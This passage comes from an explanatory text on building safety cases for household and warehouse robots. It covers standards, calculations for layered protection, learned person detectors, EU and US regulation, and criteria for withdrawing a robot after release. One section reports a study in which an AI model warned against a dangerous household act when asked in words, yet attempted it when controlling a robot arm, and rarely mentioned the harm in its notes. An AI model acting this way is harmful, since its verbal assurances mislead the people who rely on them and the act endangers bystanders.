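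If an alarm goes off while a robot is holding a pan, the right response depends on the cause. If the control policy is unreliable in that situation but the cameras work, a simple fallback controller could put the pan down. If the cameras have failed, the robot should probably hold still and call for help. The failure detector SAFE outputs only a single score, which does not distinguish between these cases. A vision-language model can describe the cause but may take too long, so the robot also needs fast, separate checks of its cameras, grip and balance to choose a response.

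The designer can do much of this work before the task starts. The robot should not lift a person or a pan until it has identified a place to put them down that a fallback controller can reach without the learned policy. If the robot cannot do this with boiling water, the maker should keep cooking blocked, as 1X does at first.

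## Combining the evidence and deciding on release

When a household robot is nearly ready for sale, its maker may have a proof of the stop logic, a few hundred measured stops, thousands of simulated runs and a calibrated monitor. Each covers different hazards under different assumptions, so someone has to judge whether together they are enough to justify release. Engineers set out that judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

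### From test reports to an argument

A safety case begins with a claim about the robot in its operating domain. The maker splits this into smaller claims, usually by hazard, until each is narrow enough for a proof, a test or a calculation to support it. The maker also records the assumptions behind each claim and the counter-evidence, meaning any result that makes the claim less likely to be true. A folder of test reports lacks this structure, so a reader may not notice that a robot which stopped correctly 300 times on dry concrete was never tested on wet kitchen tiles.

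Makers have little reason to look for counter-evidence, although it can change what the other evidence means. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes tests of an AI model on dangerous household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. When the researchers asked about the knife in words, the model's answer warned that children could cut themselves. Most answers suggested keeping the dangerous item separate and asking an adult. When the model controlled a low-cost robot arm, it attempted the dangerous act in all 15 trials.

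The robot completed the harm in only four trials, because the model and the cheap arm were bad at the task. A more capable robot would probably cause more harm. The researchers also read the model's notes from 464 calls during these trials, and only three mentioned the harm. A maker who submitted only the written answers would have convincing evidence for a false claim.

### What UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE add

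UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built from claims and lists many prompts for what the case should cover. The prompts use road vehicles as the example, but many also suit other machines. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that no human supervises the vehicle in normal operation.

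The standard's main benefit for a robot maker is a systematic way to look for gaps. Its list was written for cars and won't include a toddler under a blanket, so the maker has to extend it. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the prompts as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. According to UL, the standard sets neither a pass mark nor an acceptable level of risk.

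*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, covers the learned components and treats justified confidence in machine learning as a core part of the safety case. The method has six stages and includes reusable argument patterns, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. When AMLAS is applied to a network that recognises people, the maker must derive the acceptable miss rate from the needs of the whole robot, then show that the training and test data suit that requirement.

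SACE, also from York, covers the complete robot and its surroundings in eight stages. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes it as sitting above AMLAS. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the top claim into two parts, that the robot is sufficiently safe inside its operating domain and that it remains so when it leaves that domain. A maker who excludes stairs from that domain therefore still has to argue that the robot recognises a staircase and responds safely to it.

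SACE also calls for reasons to trust the main documents. For example, a hazard list needs a separate argument that it is complete enough. The guidance covers only work done before deployment and assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. A maker can use SACE for the outline of the case, AMLAS for each network and the UL prompts for review, but will still have to choose an acceptable level of risk and defend it.

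### A short case for the hot drink

Suppose a maker wants to sell a two-legged home robot that carries hot drinks. The operating domain is a single dry, level floor with pets and people of any age. The robot accepts only its own sealed flask and refuses drinks above 50°C. The top claim is that a robot carrying a drink seriously injures someone at most once in ten million hours. For 10,000 robots working four hours a day, that rate allows one or two serious injuries a year. The test results in the table are invented.

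| Claim | Rests on | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dropped flask does not leak | Tests | 3,000 drops without a leak | Seals wear, and owners may force the lid |
| The controller demands a stop within 0.3 s of a sensor signal | Proof | Model checking, with code generated from the model | Someone may be where the sensor has no view |
| The robot halts before it reaches a person | The stop | Scanner failure rate and the longest measured stop | The beam can pass over a toddler lying down |
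| The robot stays upright as it halts | Tests | 299 stops without a fall | A rug, a pet or a child pulling its arm |
| The robot puts the flask down before starting another task | Proof of the rule, tests of the grip | Model checking and 500 interrupted tasks | The grip sensor may report an empty hand |

The evidence for the flask claim is reasonably good. By the rule of three, 3,000 drops without a leak show that fewer than one drop in 1,000 causes a leak. If the robot drops the flask once in 1,000 hours, leaks happen less than once in a million hours. The maker must then argue that no more than one leak in ten seriously burns somebody, which is plausible for liquid at 50°C that usually lands on the floor. Even so, this hazard alone would use up the whole allowance, so the maker needs better figures or a lower temperature.

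The balance claim fails because the 299 stops show only that fewer than 1% end in a fall. If the robot stops beside a small child twice an hour, the tests cannot rule out a fall next to that child every 50 hours. That rate is 200,000 times the target, and no reasonable estimate of how many falls would miss the child could make up the difference. The maker should not release this robot into homes with toddlers, however good the flask is. A wheeled base would replace the balance claim with one about the position of the centre of mass, which is much easier to support.

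In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) use the same task to argue that safety requirements should hold even when the robot can't finish its job. They list changes that should not lead to a spill on a person or an animal: a chair moves into the path, a command specifies an unsafe speed, the cameras miss a person, the floor has less grip than expected, or a new task arrives while the robot is still holding the drink. The case above includes the last row because of the new-task example.

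According to Tsai and colleagues, any protection must still express the right requirement after the situation changes, and the robot must still be able to carry it out. For example, a robot can't follow the sound rule "put the flask down first" if toys cover every surface within reach. They also assume that a faulty task component can't bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely. This last assumption may fail if a toddler runs in from behind a door and the robot has too little time to respond.

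Their review gives a reason to worry more about the safety rules than about the mechanism that enforces them. In 30 trials of another group's safety system on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or drawing the safe boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Similarly, the proved row is the strongest in the table, but it removes only a small part of the doubt about the robot.

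### Multiplying the layers

A case often combines several imperfect protections. Suppose a learned policy issues a hazardous command once in 100 hours, a monitor misses 10% of these commands, and a separate stop fails once in 1,000 demands. If both layers must fail and they fail independently, the rate of uncaught commands is:

10⁻² × 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Now suppose 5% of the hazardous commands happen in lighting that blinds both layers. Those commands get through every time:

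0.05 × 10⁻² + 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

The rate is 500 times higher because the bad lighting is a common-cause failure, although neither layer has become worse in normal light. The table shows how many uncaught commands to expect at these rates in the same fleet, which works 14.6 million hours a year. Only some of those commands would hurt anyone.

| Arrangement | Uncaught commands per hour | Per year in the fleet |
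|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 10⁻⁶ | 15 |
| 5% of commands come in light that blinds both | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,300 |
| The same, with a light sensor that parks the robot in 99% of those cases | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 87 |
| The stop acts only when the monitor triggers it | 10⁻³ | 14,700 |

The case in the last row is easy to get wrong on a diagram. If the monitor has to trigger the stop, the two form a single chain that fails whenever either part does. Their combined failure rate is then about 10%, which is roughly the sum of their individual rates, not the product.

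Improving the monitor would barely reduce the number of commands that go uncaught in bad lighting. If it missed 1% of commands instead of 10%, the independent part of the rate would fall to a tenth, but the total would stay at about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The cheap light sensor reduces the total far more because it works when the cameras don't. Even with the sensor, bad lighting causes most of the remaining uncaught commands.

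The 5% is a share of hazardous commands. Bad light can make up only 1% of the robot's working hours and still account for 5% of these commands, because the policy uses the same cameras and also makes more mistakes in bad light. Safety layers tend to be weakest in the conditions where the policy is more likely to issue hazardous commands.

Measuring the shared part directly takes too long when the system is good. The shared part is no higher than the independent part only if both layers are disabled for at most one hazardous command in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 hazardous commands without a double failure, or 3 million hours of operation at one such command every 100 hours. Engineers can speed this up by injecting bad commands, but they then have to choose the test conditions themselves and may never try the kind of light that disables both layers.

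The alternative is to look for shared causes of failure in the design. Hawkins and colleagues expect makers to do this at every level, from the whole robot to its components. A reviewer can check whether both layers use the same parts, for example the same power supply, clock, computer or camera mount. Two networks trained on the same pictures share the gaps in those pictures, even if they run on separate computers. Two programs can also share an error if their limits came from the same mistaken measurement. Yang and colleagues add that an early error can spread through a robot's software by changing the inputs to later stages.

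### Learned software inside the safety function

Digit 5 uses learned software in its safety chain to detect people, which departs from the usual rule for fixed arms. Agility Robotics says this software runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, which Agility calls a key part of the robot's safety concept. IGX Thor is part of Halos for Robotics, NVIDIA's package of hardware and software for safety functions that use AI.

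NVIDIA says that the computer contains a "safety island", a section physically separate from the main processor, with its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA describes this section as SIL 3 capable, meaning that the hardware could form part of a SIL 3 function if everything else in the function also qualified. The rating covers faults such as a damaged memory cell, not how often the network fails to recognise a person.

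One part of the package addresses the lighting problem by checking fixed warehouse cameras for blocked lenses, lost connections and images unlike those used in training, for instance after the lights dim. If it raises an alarm, the system returns to a safe state in which a forklift's own sensors are active again. The idea is sound, but NVIDIA's announcement gives no miss rate for the detector or for the program that monitors it. NVIDIA's note on using the computer in safety systems is available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

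The same system can also remove a layer of protection. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors mistake the walls for obstacles. When the external cameras find nobody in the loading area, the system temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard protection. Suppose the cameras and the onboard sensors each miss one worker in 1,000. If their misses are independent, one worker in a million goes unnoticed when both are active. Switching off the onboard protection raises that to one in 1,000. The forklift works faster because it gives up one of its protections, so the example doesn't support NVIDIA's claim that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension". TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the safety concept, which is a weaker endorsement than certifying a finished installation.

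People still disagree about whether a learned detector can earn a performance level (PL). Agility and NVIDIA think makers can measure how well such networks perform, detect when they fail and manage the remaining risk. Both companies are working on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for functional safety and AI that NVIDIA describes as upcoming. For now, NVIDIA's inspectors use ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, alongside the older safety standards.

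The opposing argument is that a network's hourly failure rate, unlike a relay's, depends on where it is used. A relay fails at random as it ages, so its maker can estimate a rate that holds in any factory. A network usually misses people for systematic reasons. If it misses someone kneeling in a dark jacket once, it will tend to do so every time. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often people at a site kneel in dark jackets, and a certificate issued for one warehouse may be wrong for another. The Siemens humanoid researchers took a similar view of learned stop monitors.

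The calculation supports the sceptics if the network works alone. Suppose ten people an hour approach a robot. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for PL d, the network may miss at most one approach in ten million. Showing this takes about 30 million independent approaches without a miss. If a laser scanner guards the same area and misses one person in 1,000, the network may miss up to one in 10,000, and 30,000 approaches without a miss are enough. A well-funded company could run that test. The combined figure is again valid only if the two sensors fail independently, which is more plausible for a laser and a camera than for two cameras.

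A learned detector could plausibly contribute to a rated safety function in a warehouse with trained adults, controlled lighting and a second kind of sensor. The same argument doesn't hold in a home, where postures, ages and lighting vary too much, and the available evidence doesn't support claiming a performance level for the detector there.

NVIDIA sells the computer, leads the committee work on TS 22440 and runs an accredited laboratory that inspects products built on its platform. Agility is using that laboratory for Digit's safety software and AI components. An outside company such as TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions must then issue the final certificate. NVIDIA says makers save time because nobody has to reassess the platform from scratch. A buyer should find out whether the outside company ran its own tests on the person detector or relied on NVIDIA's report.

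### Who decides

The maker decides whether a robot is fit to sell for a stated operating domain. In a factory, an integrator then checks whether a particular installation stays inside that domain, and the employer decides whether staff may work there. An assessor can refuse a certificate but doesn't run the business. A regulator sets the minimum evidence and can take a product off the market.

The maker and the employer each depend on information that the other has. In the warehouse example, heavier foot traffic raised the required performance level from d to e. Only the employer would notice the extra traffic, and they would not know it mattered unless the maker had told them. The safety case should therefore state limits on such conditions as quantities a site manager can count.

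A home has no integrator or employer, so parents end up judging whether the robot suits their kitchen, without training and often without knowing that anyone expects them to. A maker who sells to families has to do that work in advance, either through the design or by checking the home before switching functions on.

### European law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets health and safety requirements that makers must meet before selling a machine in the EU, and it addresses software, autonomous systems and AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Software that works as a safety component can count as machinery, according to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*. Makers of household robots should first check whether the regulation covers their product,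 because many electrical household appliances fall under other EU rules instead.

Makers of most machines may assess conformity themselves. Part A of Annex I lists exceptions that need an independent assessor, called a notified body. These exceptions include safety components with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with safety systems of this kind built in. For a built-in system, the assessor examines only that system, not the whole machine. A learned person detector that triggers the stop might therefore need this assessment, while a learned policy that only decides how to carry a bin might not.

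The word "self-evolving" could mean only software that keeps learning after delivery, or it could also include a network that the maker trained once and then froze. The risk that a frozen detector misses a child is the same under either reading, so a careful maker would seek the independent assessment anyway.

The EU AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems stopped applying directly to machinery on 27 July 2026, when an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force. The European Commission must write those duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the transfer includes Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act, which cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The consolidated Machinery Regulation in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) dates from 29 May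 2026, so a maker who uses it must add the July changes.

Industry welcomed the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that avoiding a second conformity assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does work that mechanical guards used to do, and that people can die if it fails.

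Machinery will lack binding AI-specific duties for a while, as the critics say. But the transfer is due on the same date that the AI Act's own high-risk rules start to apply, so the change creates an additional gap only if the Commission is late or weakens the duties. Meanwhile, the general health and safety requirements apply in full, and makers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers that they must carry out risk assessments even before harmonised standards exist, using current technical standards and taking the state of science into account. Under that advice, a company with a learned detector cannot wait for TS 22440 before assessing the risks.

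### American workplace and consumer rules

The United States has no comparable assessment before sale. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Federal rules on guarding machines and disconnecting power during maintenance also apply to robots. These duties fall on the employer, so a warehouse that removes the barriers around a humanoid needs its own reasons to believe this is safe, and a sales brochure's claim that the robot is "cooperatively safe" would be a weak defence after an accident.

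The main federal law for household robots is the Consumer Product Safety Act. A maker generally doesn't need permission to sell one. If the maker learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must report this to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. Most official scrutiny therefore comes after families have the robot. Agility Robotics reports that members of both parties in Congress are pursuing rules similar to Europe's.

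### Keeping the case valid after release

A safety case describes one combination of hardware, software and operating domain, so when any of these changes, the maker has to decide which parts of the case are no longer valid. Zheng and colleagues argue that assurance should continue throughout a robot's life, and that problems found in use should lead to new tests and corrected proofs.

| Change | What may still hold | What needs new evidence |
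|---|---|---|
| A retrained policy with the same speed and load limits | Proof of the stop logic, measured stops | Rate of hazardous commands, monitor thresholds, runs with dummies |
| A new person-detection network | Braking distances | Detection tests and the search for shared causes |
| A new balance controller | Sensor tests | Every stop measurement and the fall rate |
| A new skill, such as opening an oven | Component tests | The hazard list and every claim it affects |
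| A flask from another supplier | Claims about movement | Leak and temperature tests |

After retraining the policy, the maker must also recheck the layer calculation, which is based on a rate of one hazardous command in 100 hours. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 hours without such a command. Ten test robots running day and night could do this in 30 hours, so even weekly updates are feasible. The test must include poor lighting, or a new policy could pass despite being more dangerous after dark than the old one.

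Data from the fleet can quickly expose a false claim of independence. Suppose 200 robots each work four hours a day, for a total of 24,000 hours in the first 30 days. At the claimed rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance of even one command getting past both layers is about 2%. If the lighting problem is real, the maker should expect about 12 such commands. Even one in the first month is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate. Because these failures would happen in people's homes, the first homes should have no small children and the flasks should contain lukewarm water.

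The two layers can't report an event that both missed, so the maker needs another source of reports, such as a contact sensor, a button the owner can press after a fright, or a review of randomly chosen recordings with the family's consent. Near-miss reports also have to reach someone with the authority to stop shipments.

The maker should write the criteria for withdrawal before release, when no revenue depends on interpreting them generously. For the drink robot, they might be:

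- After any burn, or any fall onto a person, the maker disables drink-carrying across the fleet on the same day.
- After one double failure in the first month, the maker pauses further deliveries.
- If near misses per hour double after an update, the maker restores the previous version.

A command that disables drink-carrying should take effect only after the robot has put down its load, and the maker has to test this as carefully as any other stop.

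Owners and later assessors need a record of all this. Zheng and colleagues suggest documenting the operating assumptions, test conditions, uncertainty, monitoring, fallback behaviour and known limitations. Each robot's record should also include its exact software version, because without it nobody can tell which evidence applies to which machine.

### Grounds for refusing release

An assessor should refuse release if any of the following is true:

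1. The maker has not stated how much risk is acceptable, or chose the figure after seeing the test results.
2. The operating domain depends on a condition that nobody can enforce, such as parents always keeping toddlers away.
3. A known hazard has no claim, or a claim has no evidence beyond the maker's word.
4. The robot can fall on someone who can't get clear, and nobody has established how often it falls.
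5. The fallback needs the same part whose failure triggers it.
6. The learned policy can bypass the safety function or change its limits.
7. The case multiplies failure rates without a search for shared causes.
8. A learned detector is the only protection for people, and its tests left out ages, postures or lighting that the operating domain includes.
9. The evidence comes from another software version, another body or a robot that worked behind barriers, and the maker has not shown that it carries over.
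10. The file contains no counter-evidence, or the maker won't disclose failed tests.
11. The maker can't restore an earlier software version, or nobody has clear authority to stop the fleet.
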